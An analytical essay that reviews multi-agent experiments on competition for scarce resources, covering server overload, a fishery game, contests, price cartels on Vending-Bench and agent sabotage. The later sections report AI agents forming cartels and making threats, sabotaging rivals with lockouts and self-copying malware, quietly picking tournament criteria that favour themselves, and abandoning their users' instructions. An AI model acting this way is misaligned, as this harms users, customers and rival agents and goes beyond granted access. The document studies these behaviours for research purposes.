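With four agents, a correlation of one third doubles the variance of total demand, and larger swings around the capacity usually mean more overload. However, swings alone cannot explain the 72.5% overload rate. Each overload requires at least three attempts, so average demand must have been at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2, above the capacity of 2. The larger models must have tried too often on average, whether or not they also acted together. The optimistic agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, and they overloaded the system because each tried in about nine rounds out of ten.

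Two of the paper's figures also cannot both be right if they describe the same runs. If demand exceeds capacity in 72.5% of rounds and each overload involves at least three of the four agents, the average agent must contribute to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with larger models in a category whose members contributed to an overload in 21% of rounds on average. The size comparison is therefore a reason to test newer models, but it is not yet good evidence that capability itself makes overload worse.

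### Five agents that share a server

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, five agents shared a server with a capacity of 20 teraflops (a unit of computing speed). The agents produced images, text, video, code and speech, and more compute improved the quality of their work. In each round, an agent could ask for between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the total request X was at most 20, every agent got what it asked for. If X was higher, the server multiplied each request by (20/X)². The total delivered was then 400/X, so the further requests rose above 20, the less compute the group received.

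When all five agents ask for 4, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 and the rest still ask for 4, it gets 5.6 and each of the others gets 2.8. If all ask for 8, each gets only 2. Asking for 8 gives an agent the most compute whatever the others do, because the other four must ask for at least 8 between them, and an agent's allocation rises with its request until that request equals theirs combined. Agents that cared only about their own compute would therefore all ask for 8 and get half of what they would get if they all asked for 4, as in a prisoner's dilemma with five players.

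Huang and colleagues gave the agents two goals, to do their own task well and to avoid overloading the server, and varied the order of priority. One set of instructions put the agent's own task first, another put avoiding overload first, and a third gave no order. Each set was tested in three repetitions of five rounds. Putting avoiding overload first or giving no order led to less overload than putting the task first, but no set eliminated it, even though the agents received a report on allocations and reductions after every round. Some agents kept their requests high throughout, which Huang and colleagues interpret as relying on others to cut back.

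The failure under the second set of instructions is the most informative because all five agents had the same first priority, and they could have satisfied it by asking for 4 units each, which would have left no compute idle. They still disagreed over who should give up task quality, and this was enough to keep total demand too high. However, the experiment was small, and its sharing rule rewarded the largest request. A quota or a price per unit would change that incentive.

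### Agents that act alike

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon started background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

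Anthropic attributes failures of this kind to the agents' similarity. Agents with the same model, tools and instructions tend to make the same choice even when they have many options, so if one makes a bad decision, the others are likely to make it too. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently gave their branch of the code the same name.

The agents' similarity may explain why they all came up with the same tactic, but incentives could also explain the flood. If a free place goes to whichever agent requests it first, an agent gains by sending requests more often, and its rivals then have to do the same, however different they are. Running the same queue with a mixture of models would help separate the two explanations. If the system could have handled at most 117 jobs, the flood wasted requests but no capacity.

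In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of similarity by giving agents a shared goal. In one test, two copies of a model had ten steps to collect eight balls without communicating. If both chose the same ball in a step, neither got it. With randomness in the models' output turned off, the pair never finished, because both chose the same ball, collided and then changed their choices in the same way. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the names did not specify how to divide the balls.

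Some randomness helps agents choose different targets, but two agents that choose among eight balls independently and with the same probabilities will pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time. They can do better only if something distinguishes them. Yuan and colleagues therefore asked each agent to work out a division of the whole task from the scene and then take the part that matched its role. Across all their scenarios, including some where agents had to choose the same target, this raised the success rate to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% when the agents tried to predict each other's moves.

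These collisions are coordination failures, because both agents want all the balls collected. Competing agents may sometimes overload a resource for the same reason, and they could then reduce the overload without giving up any of their goals. When there is too little for everyone, however, agreeing on a division also means deciding who gets less.

*The agents, they just want to talk*, an informal report by the blogger snats from September 2026, describes five GPT-5.6 agents that were told to "live as long as possible" on a limited budget of output tokens, the units of text that a model produces. Each agent had 5,000 tokens, and a common pool held 2,000 more and refilled from time to time. The first agent to notice that it could draw on the pool rushed to claim the tokens, but the agents later began to leave each other notes about collaborating. In a second session, where each agent had 2,000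 tokens, one took 1,750 from another, which the software allowed by mistake.

This is weak evidence of how agents usually behave. It comes from a few sessions run by one person, without a comparison group, and the agents' only task was to keep going, so every extra token was useful to them.

### Stocks that overuse can destroy

Unlike a server, a fish stock may not recover as soon as demand falls. GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether language-model agents can manage such a resource. As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes it, five copies of a model privately decide each month how much to take from a shared stock, which then grows back at a fixed rate. The sustainable limit is the most they can take in total without leaving less for the next month.

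In the original experiments, only a small fraction of models sustained the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures occurred because the models could not reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much. Those models are now old, but researchers still use the game. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to study how relationships between agents affect cooperation over up to twelve months of fishing. Yuan and colleagues' method of dividing tasks also helped in GovSim when the agents could not communicate. Agents using it had a total gain of 400, compared with 207 for agents that predicted each other's actions.

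The most detailed recent experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, uses electricity instead of fish. Four copies of a model each manage a supply that needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) every night and has a surplus of 7.25 kWh during the day, so each is 2.75 kWh short and the group is 11 kWh short. The agents can draw on a shared reserve of up to 60 kWh, switch off some of their demand, or buy from the grid as a last resort. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. Once empty, it refills only if the agents contribute to it.

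Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instructed the agents to maintain their own supply for as long as the run lasted. They warned the agents that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but did not ask them to preserve it. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the run would last 24 rounds. The researchers kept demand fixed and varied how quickly the reserve could refill. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was, averaged over the rounds and over ten runs per model. Half full means half of the reserve's current capacity, which heavy use can reduce.

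| Fastest refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as the group needed, and overused it when it could not. At the slowest rate, the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. At least 93% of the energy they had to buy from the grid was bought in the second half of the run.

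The agents could have avoided this with little restraint. At the slowest rate, the group needed 1.83 kWh per round more than the reserve could replace. Ignoring wear on the reserve, the group could have closed this gap if each agent had switched off about 0.46 kWh of its 10 kWh of night-time demand, or less than 5%.

Self-interest alone may not explain the failure either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what agents would do if each maximised only its own service, weighting later rounds by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.95, the agents preserve the reserve at every refill rate. With a factor of 0.90, they deplete it about as badly as the language models did. An agent that puts enough weight on its own later supply has a reason to hold back, even if it puts none on what the others receive. Agents in the one-off server example had no such reason, because overuse did not reduce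 what they could use later.

Grok's and Gemini's agents did worse than steady restraint would have done, even within the experiment's 24 rounds. The length of the run matters because the calculated agents plan for an endless future, and depleting a reserve is less of a mistake if the game is about to end. Over 24 rounds, the necessary restraint would have meant switching off about 44 kWh in total. Under the researchers' payoff formula, this is equivalent to buying 22 kWh from the grid. Grok's agents bought 28 kWh on average and Gemini's bought 40. GPT's agents bought 17 kWh, so whether they also did worse depends on how much demand they switched off.

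The calculation considers only agents that contribute, switch off and request fixed proportions throughout, and it finds only approximate equilibria. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim to know why the models behaved as they did. Poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same result. Letting the models reason more reduced Gemini's average shortfall at the slowest refill rate from 45.5% to 10.2%, but made no statistically significant difference for GPT or Grok.

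These agents had no way to make rules together. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a version of GovSim in which five agents propose and vote on rules for a fishery, and the software enforces the result. When fish were abundant, this raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. The benefit disappeared when the fishery could not support all five through fishing alone. Rules can only determine who goes without when a supply is too small for everyone, though they can prevent agents from destroying one that would have been sufficient.

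## Why an agent takes more than it needs, and what others lose

Agents that overuse a supply may still use everything they take, but an agent can also take units it has no present use for. In the ten-unit example, A had no reason to take more than the six units its task needs. In real situations, an agent often has a reason. It may be unsure how much it will need, or expect others to claim the supply first. It may also benefit when a rival goes without, or be able to use what it already holds to gain more.

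### Reserves, early claims and denial

Suppose A has to draw its units before it knows how many its task needs. On four nights out of five, six units are enough. Otherwise the task needs eight. A succeeds 80% of the time if it draws six and always succeeds if it draws eight. The two extra units do A no harm, but they lower B's chance of success from 0.67 to 0.33, and on four nights out of five nobody uses them. Much of B's loss comes from A having to draw before it knows what it needs. If A could find out first and still draw before B, A would always succeed and B's average chance would be 0.60.

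An agent may also claim resources early because another agent could take them first. Suppose the ten units are prepaid credits, and A and B each have a task next week that needs six. Neither needs any credits today, but whichever draws second will find only four left. Each therefore has a reason to draw now, even though its task might be cancelled and the credits left unused. If A were alone, it would have no reason to hurry, but it might still keep a reserve.

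Taking units to deny them to a rival makes sense only if the agent taking them benefits from the rival's shortage. In the ten-unit example, A gains nothing from B's shortage because A's success depends only on its own units. But suppose A and B sell drinks from neighbouring machines, and B's customers walk over to A when B runs out. A could then profit from buying the supplier's last crates even if it never sold them, as long as the extra customers brought in more than the crates cost. In the grid experiments, an agent can also keep resources from a rival by blocking a corridor, without taking anything.

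An observer who sees A draw eight units cannot tell which of these motives it has, but changing the circumstances can help. If A draws only six once it knows exactly what its task needs, it was keeping a reserve. If A no longer draws early once it is guaranteed a share for later, it was trying to take units before others did.

### When holdings help to win more

The resources an agent already holds can help it get more. Money buys a place at the front of a queue, large orders earn discounts, and a faster processor finishes paid work sooner. Whether this leads to dominance depends on how strongly an agent's lead in holdings affects its share of new supply.

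Suppose two agents start with six and four units, ten new units arrive each round, and the agents keep everything they get. The table shows the leader's share of all units under three rules.

| New units go to the agents in proportion to | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square roots of their holdings | 60% | 58% | 56% | 55% |
| Their holdings | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
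| The squares of their holdings | 60% | 65% | 69% | 78% |

The leader starts with 1.5 times as much as the other agent. Under the proportional rule, it also gets 1.5 times as many new units, so the ratio between them stays the same. Under the squared rule, it gets 1.5², or 2.25, times as many, which increases its lead and gives it a larger share of the next ten. In general, if agents receive new units in proportion to their holdings raised to some power, the leader's share of the total grows when that power is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

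An agent can lose share while its stock grows. Under the squared rule, the smaller agent's stock grows from 4 units to more than 13 in five rounds, but it receives 3.1 of the new units in the first round and fewer than one in the fifth. This decline harms the agent if it needs new units every round or if its success depends on its share.

Luck can also make one agent dominant when the rule is proportional. Suppose the ten new units go to a single winner, and each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the holdings. A leader that starts with 60% of all units has 80% after one round if it wins and 30% if it loses, so its share is still 60% on average.

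### What a contest costs

An agent with large holdings can often win more because it can spend more. Economists call a competition a contest when agents spend resources to raise their share of a prize and do not get those resources back. In the simplest version, an agent's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending.

If the prize is worth V, an agent that spends x while the others spend y in total has a payoff of Vx/(x + y) − x. We can find the equilibrium for n identical agents in three steps:

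1. Each extra unit of spending costs 1 and brings in Vy/(x + y)². The agent stops where these are equal, which means Vy = (x + y)².
2. If all the agents spend the same amount, the others spend y = (n − 1)x in total. The condition then becomes V(n − 1)x = n²x².
3. Each agent therefore spends x = V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

For a prize of 100, this gives:

| Agents | Each spends | Total spending | Each agent's payoff |
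|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two agents together spend half of the prize's value, and ten spend 90% of it. In each case the agents end up with equal shares, which they would also have received if they had all spent very little, because each agent's spending only offsets that of the others.

Agents spend more in a contest when small differences in spending have a larger effect on their shares. If the shares depend on the squares of what the agents spend, the same calculation shows that two agents spend V/2 each, which together equals the whole prize. So the exponent that lets a leader extend its lead in the compounding example also makes rivals spend more.

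Whether the resources agents use to compete are wasted depends on where they go. Agents that flood a job queue with requests use up bandwidth and nobody benefits, but if they pay the owner of the prize, the owner gains the money they spend.

### Contests funded by past winnings

In the derivation, agents can spend as much as they like. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead models agents that fight with what they have accumulated. In each round, 10,000 simulated players on a square grid each meet their four neighbours. Two cooperators each earn 1. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns between 1 and 2 and the cooperator gets nothing. A fighter forces a contest on any neighbour. Each side stakes a fixed fraction of its total resources, divided among its contests that round, and the winner takes the loser's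 stake. Every player then loses 10% of its resources, and players tend to copy richer neighbours.

As in the compounding example, an exponent sets how much a larger stake helps. Suppose one player stakes six units and another stakes four. With an exponent of 1, the richer player wins 60% of the time. It gains four units if it wins and loses six otherwise, so it breaks even on average. With an exponent of 2, it wins 69% of the time and gains 0.92 units on average. With an exponent of one half, it wins 55% of the time and loses 0.49 units on average.

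Fighters died out when players staked too little of their resources. When players staked more than a critical fraction, fighters could coexist with cooperators and helped cooperation survive at levels of temptation where defectors would otherwise have taken over. But de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues concentrated on exponents below 1, which favour the poorer side of each contest, so their result is weak evidence about contests in which wealth compounds. The players also copy their neighbours without planning ahead, unlike an agent that deliberately saves resources for later contests.

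### Language models as bidders

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang had copies of Gemini Pro play the proportional contest, bidding for shares of a network's capacity. In their two-agent example, the whole capacity was worth 2 to each agent, so in equilibrium each would bid 0.5 and receive a payoff of 0.5. When told to maximise their payoff in only the current round, the agents settled on the equilibrium. When the instructions covered several rounds but gave no advice, the agents changed their bids very slowly, and the result depended on their random opening bids.

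A third set of instructions covered ten rounds and explained that if everyone cuts their bids by the same factor, they get the same shares at lower cost. It told the agents to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids from others and punish exploitation. The agents' bids then fell, and their payoffs approached the best joint result.

In one round, one agent bid 0.1 and received 0.57, while the other bid 0.2 and received 1.13. The lower bidder decided to stay at 0.1, reasoning that it was still doing better than at the equilibrium and that the other might follow. If both had bid 0.1, each would have received 0.90. But an agent facing a bid of 0.1 can get the most in that round, 1.21, by bidding about 0.35, so low bids last only if agents expect later rounds in which others can respond.

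The experiment shows that Gemini can follow a plan for mutual restraint, but the instructions supplied the plan, so the result is little evidence of whether the model would find one by itself. The payoffs Yao, Chen and Zhang plot for this game come from only three trials. When there were more than two agents, they also needed to see one another's bids to cooperate. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not approach the best joint result. Yao, Chen and Zhang found this surprising, because an agent can calculate its payoff from the total, and suggested that the agents care about fairness. A simpler explanation is that the total does not show whether one agent bid much more or several bid slightly more, so the agents cannot tell whom to match or punish.

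Whether low bidding counts as cooperation also depends on whose interests are counted. The agents use all of the capacity whether they bid high or low. If the network's owner keeps the bids, its income falls from 1.00 at the equilibrium to 0.20 when both agents bid 0.1. For the owner, the agents have formed a buyers' cartel. If the agents had instead been spending on something useless, such as duplicate requests, spending less would have been a real saving.

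### Speed races between trading programs

Trading firms have been in an expensive contest of this kind for years. When a share's price changes on one market, some offers on other markets are briefly out of date. The fastest program can buy at the old price before the seller's program withdraws the offer. Firms therefore pay for faster equipment even when what they have is fast enough for any other purpose.

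Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using message records from the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to trade. They found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large companies. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses.

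The average race was worth very little, but the paper estimates that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year in total. In the proportional contest, six equal firms would spend five-sixths of that prize on speed, or about $4.2 billion. That formula is only a rough guide here, because the fastest firm takes the whole prize. Other investors also pay, since firms that expect to lose some races offer worse prices to everyone. The paper estimates that ending the races would lower this cost of trading by 17%.

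### Three agents and twenty cheap hours

Huang and colleagues tested whether agents would monopolise a scarce resource by controlling access to it. Three agents, A, B and C, each had to run the same two-stage job on one graphics processor. The first stage took six hours and the second took four. The first 20 hours cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. Each agent started with $180, just enough for a first stage at the lower price, and earned $500 for completing it. A second stage at the higher price cost $600, which was more than the agent would then have.

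The agents queued in the order A, B, C. An agent that finished a stage went to the back and could use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front. A did this after its first stage in four of six trials, always choosing C because B was already next. In some logs, A's stated reason was to gain an ally. In others, it noted that the move would destabilise its competitors without changing its own profit, which is a form of denial. C returned the favour in four trials and moved B to the front in the other two.

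When guarantees were free, the agents tended to run in the order A, C, A, C. These four stages took exactly 20 hours, so A and C finished their jobs but B did not. When a guarantee cost $80, the order began A, C, A. By then A had finished its job and had no reason to pay for another guarantee. C completed only its first stage.

Huang and colleagues report fewer monopolisation failures with the fee, but the fee did not help B. Once A, C and then A again had taken their cheap hours, only four were left. That was too few for B's first stage, and B could not afford the $900 it would have cost later. The researchers count a failure only if some of the agents use up the whole cheap period, so this case does not count as one, even though four cheap hours went unused and one fewer job was done.

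The supply was also too small for all three agents. Without guarantees, their first stages would have taken 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and none of them could have afforded the second stage. The alliance between A and C therefore produced the largest possible number of finished jobs. B could still object to being the one left out, since choosing two of the three agents at random would have finished just as many jobs and given each agent a two-in-three chance. The experiment shows that such alliances can form, but six trials are too few to show how often to expect them.

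### Vending machines on the same street

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, has language models run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. In the solo version, a model starts with $500 and one machine. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The competitors in the July 2026 round were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, the models knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. They could complain to a simulated management, which never intervened.

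Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with its rivals over the six games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

Another report from July describes an episode in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the lower price the next day. Such a cartel is fragile because a one-cent cut can win nearly all the customers until the others respond.

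Opus 5 also tried to gain control over its rivals' supplies. According to Inc. Russia, it began selling goods wholesale, offered its rivals discounts only if they charged retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although the rules allowed it only one. It could have run its own machine without doing any of this. But a wholesaler can earn money on its competitors' sales as well as its own, and can influence their prices as long as they depend on it.

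These efforts did not put Opus 5 in first place. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports Arena balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The record of $11,182 that some news reports attribute to the competition is Opus 5's average over five runs of the solo version, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*.

Other Claude models have made similar plans. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

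The instructions may explain part of this behaviour. In an earlier Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview, according to a page of notes titled *Andon Labs*, the models were told that only the most profitable agents would continue to operate and the rest would be shut down. Under that rule, a rival's loss is as useful to an agent as its own gain, which gives it a motive to keep resources from rivals. If the July games used the same instruction, they show how models behave when survival depends on rank, a harsher condition than most business tasks impose. The models also knew that they were in a simulation, and Inc. Russia reports that the researchers considered the evidence too anecdotal to compare models confidently.

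In the September 2026 round, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 played four Arena games without colluding. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. A shared market and a profit goal are therefore not enough to produce a cartel, and whether one forms depends heavily on the model. All three models still earned less than when they played alone.

| Model | Solo average, six runs | Arena average, four games | Difference |
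|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

The sum of the three models' average balances was 22% lower in the Arena. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few games, but we would expect balances to fall when sellers share customers. If competition lowered prices, customers may have gained part of what the sellers lost.

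Models that collude more do not reliably earn more either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and earned less. But GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo average, $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied.

### What other agents and their users lose

When one agent accumulates a resource, the others can complete fewer tasks, which is the loss that POWER measures. They may also pay more for what they can still get. Suppose spare compute is worth 2 to any seller and 8 to B. If two agents are selling, each gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to 2, and B gains almost 6 by buying. If A acquires both stocks, it can charge B almost 8, so B still gets the compute but nearly all the benefit of the trade goes to A.

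Several sellers can do the same by not undercutting one another. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents sold identical goods that cost them 10 per unit. The agent with the lowest price made the sale, and all three could exchange messages. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also advised the agents to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they added a patient personality. Five runs per version are too few to show that the personality caused the difference. Nobody had asked the agents to coordinate, but buyers still faced high or rising prices in four of the fifteen runs.

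Buyers can also become dependent on a competitor that supplies their stock. The price may be fair today, but the competitor can later raise it, attach conditions or stop selling. This risk is greatest when there is no other supplier. Opus 5 attached conditions to the discounts it offered. A rival that accepted would have saved money on supplies but given up control of its retail prices, and its customers would have paid more.

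Accumulation also affects deals that have nothing to do with the resource. Suppose A and B can do a joint project worth 10, and each could earn 4 alone. Working together produces an extra 2, and if they split this equally, each gets 5. Now suppose A first takes resources that B relies on, so that B could earn only 1 alone. Working together now produces an extra 5, and an equal split gives A 6.5 and B 3.5. B accepts worse terms because its alternative is worse. A can therefore have a reason to deny B resources even if A doesn't care about its rank and never uses what it takes.

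Some agents will stop competing. In the contest for a prize of 100, five agents each get a payoff of 4. If taking part also costs each of them 3, each still gains 1. If one agent's accumulation raises B's cost to 5, B would lose 1 by taking part, so it does better to leave. The payoff of each remaining agent then rises to 6.25 before the cost of taking part. B's exit partly benefits the group, because total spending on the contest falls from 80 to 75. But B's users lose its service and have to find another agent, probably one that benefited from B's departure.

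### What limits accumulation

Holding costs discourage some kinds of accumulation more than others. In the reserve example, two extra units raise A's chance of success by 0.20. If the holding cost per unit is equivalent to a 0.10 drop in that chance, A gains nothing from the reserve, and if the cost is higher, A is better off with only six units. A charge that starts when an agent claims a unit also makes early claims less attractive. But an agent will keep adding to its holdings if the extra units bring in more than they cost. Even without a holding cost, hoarding is limited when supplies can't be stored, as with processor-hours.

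Rivals can also retaliate. In another experiment, Yao, Chen and Zhang had two agents play the Cournot game, which works like the server that slows down under load. Each agent started at the equilibrium quantity of 5 and gradually lowered it to 3.75, which gave the best joint result of 28.1 each per round. The researchers then made one agent take 5.625. The other raised its own quantity to 5, then returned to 3.75 when the first agent dropped to 2.5.

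The payoffs explain why this response can work. Taking 5.625 against an agent that stays at 3.75 earns 31.6, a gain of 3.5 for one round. Taking the same amount against an agent that responds with 5 earns 24.6, which is 3.5 less than cooperation. One round of retaliation therefore cancels the gain, and further rounds turn it into a loss. But the threat works only if there is a next round. Agents in the same game began to take more as the end approached, and one of them played its most profitable reply in the final round. Retaliation also worked best between similar agents. When one agent valued the resource much more than the other, both stopped cooperating and did what was best for themselves.

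Depletion does not reliably limit the larger agent's share. If two agents lose the same percentage of their holdings every round, the losses alone do not change their shares. But new units then make up a larger part of what they hold, so under the squared rule the leader's share grows faster than it would without depletion. Depletion protects the smaller agent only if large holdings lose a greater percentage than small ones, for example because storage space runs out.

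Depletion limits agents that take from others without producing anything. In the model by de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues, a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators can keep its resources at 36, because its earnings replace what it loses. Fights only move resources between players, so without cooperators, total resources shrink by 10% a round and halve in about seven rounds, whoever wins. Fighters as a group therefore depend on cooperators, but a single fighter gains little by sparing a cooperator that its neighbours can still attack.

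## Sabotage, deception and truces between competing agents

An agent can also get more of a scarce resource by acting against its rival, for example by shutting it out, undoing its work or lying to it. Agents have more reason to do this when they cannot divide the resource, when they expect each other to attack, and when attacking takes little effort.

### When blocking a rival pays

Suppose A can block B completely and then use as many of the ten units of compute as it needs. A's chance of success becomes 1.00, so its gain from blocking B depends on what its chance would be if it left B alone.

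| Situation | A's chance if it leaves B alone | Gain from blocking B |
|---|---|---|
| They would split the units 5/5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Each task needs six units, and they would toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| They would split 5/5, but A sees an even chance that B will block it | 0.42 | 0.58 |

A does better by blocking B if the gain is larger than the resulting loss in A's own chance of success. If blocking lowers its chance of success by 0.30, A would leave B alone if it expected an equal split, but would block B if only one task could succeed or if it expected B to attack. Such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because if A and B each expect the other to attack, both have a reason to strike first, although neither would do so if it trusted the other.

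### Learning to attack in the Gathering game

In an early experiment at the AI company DeepMind, agents learned to attack each other even though attacks earned no reward. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents by reinforcement learning in a game called Gathering. Each apple an agent picked earned a reward of 1 and grew back after a set time. The agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed a player from the game for a while. The only reason to fire was to have the apples to oneself.

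The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed away, and counted how often the trained agents fired. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when hits removed the rival for longer.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an agent can pick at most 0.5 apples per step, two agents share the crop equally, and an attacker loses ten steps of picking per attack. A removed rival stays away for 25 steps in the version of the game that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses to test strategies written by language models. The table gives the attacker's net gain in apples for absences of 25 and 50 steps.

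| Apples that grow per step | Each picks with both present | One picks alone | Gain, rival away 25 steps | Gain, rival away 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +3.0 | +8.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5.0 | −5.0 |

When apples are scarce, an agent that attacks its rival can take all the apples the rival would have picked. When they are plentiful, there are already more than the attacker can pick, so it only loses time. The agents could have shared the apples in every case, so agents may attack each other even over a resource they can divide.

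Leibo and colleagues also matched peaceful agents against aggressive ones. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An attacker had the apples to itself after removing a peaceful rival. Two attackers took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an attacker had none. Agents therefore had a reason to attack whether or not they expected their rival to attack.

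Agents that gave more weight to later rewards attacked more, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In their second game, two wolves earned more by hunting together, and agents with larger networks cooperated more because cooperation was the harder skill in that game. These results imply only that more capable agents can learn profitable behaviour that is too difficult for simpler ones, not that they are more aggressive in general.

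### Three agents told to rewrite the same program

The agents in Gathering had a beam and learned to use it over millions of steps. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, language models devised their own ways to attack within hours. Three copies of a Claude model each had to move the same backend, the part of a software service that runs on a server, from Python to another language. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each worked from its own virtual machine, and the backend ran on a fourth. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

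Only one agent could succeed, as when two tasks each need six of ten units. Blocking a rival was also easy, since the agents had administrator rights on the shared machine. All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose, and began sabotaging the others' work while protecting their own. They stopped one another's programs, shut one another out of the machine and disguised their code as a rival's. Anthropic says the sabotage became increasingly aggressive and included malware that copied itself.

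The agents had little reason to suspect malice at the start. An agent that finds its code replaced cannot tell from this alone whether the other agent wants to harm it or has received a different instruction. Once the sabotage begins, hostility becomes a more reasonable explanation. Disguised code may also lead an agent to blame and attack the wrong rival.

Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out, by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue, and by truce if all agents agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

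The 98% figure measures only how the conflicts ended, not the damage the agents did first. In some runs, agents based on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview locked the others out, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. In one run, Mythos Preview considered removing the others' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the service unusable.

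Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out tasks and willingness to cooperate are separate, since a more capable model can also use force sooner. It suspects that successful agents are better at considering what the others are trying to do and at judging when to stop and defer to a person. The experiment did not test these explanations separately. A further test could tell some agents from the start that the others had conflicting instructions. If the sabotage disappeared, the main cause would be agents misreading each other's motives, and if it continued, the cause would be that only one of them could succeed.

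### What truces cost users and customers

In many of the successful episodes, the agents left notes in the shared code, apologising for the sabotage and proposing a truce. They removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a person to intervene. Asking for intervention delays the work but leaves the decision to someone who may have the authority to make it.

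In several other episodes, agents based on Mythos 5 settled the matter themselves with a tournament. Each entered a version of the program in its assigned language, and the fastest or otherwise best-performing version would win. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. It reminded itself to avoid being "seen as metric shopping". The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

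A tournament is better than four hours of sabotage if it leaves one working program instead of none. But it gives one user what they asked for and the other two nothing, and none of the three agreed to the contest. Performance may also have been the wrong test. Suppose the TypeScript user wanted that language because their whole team knows it, and would benefit three times as much as the Rust user. The tournament would then produce the less valuable outcome, while the users could have found the better one by talking to each other. Honouring the result would not help, because the agents would have agreed to measure the wrong thing.

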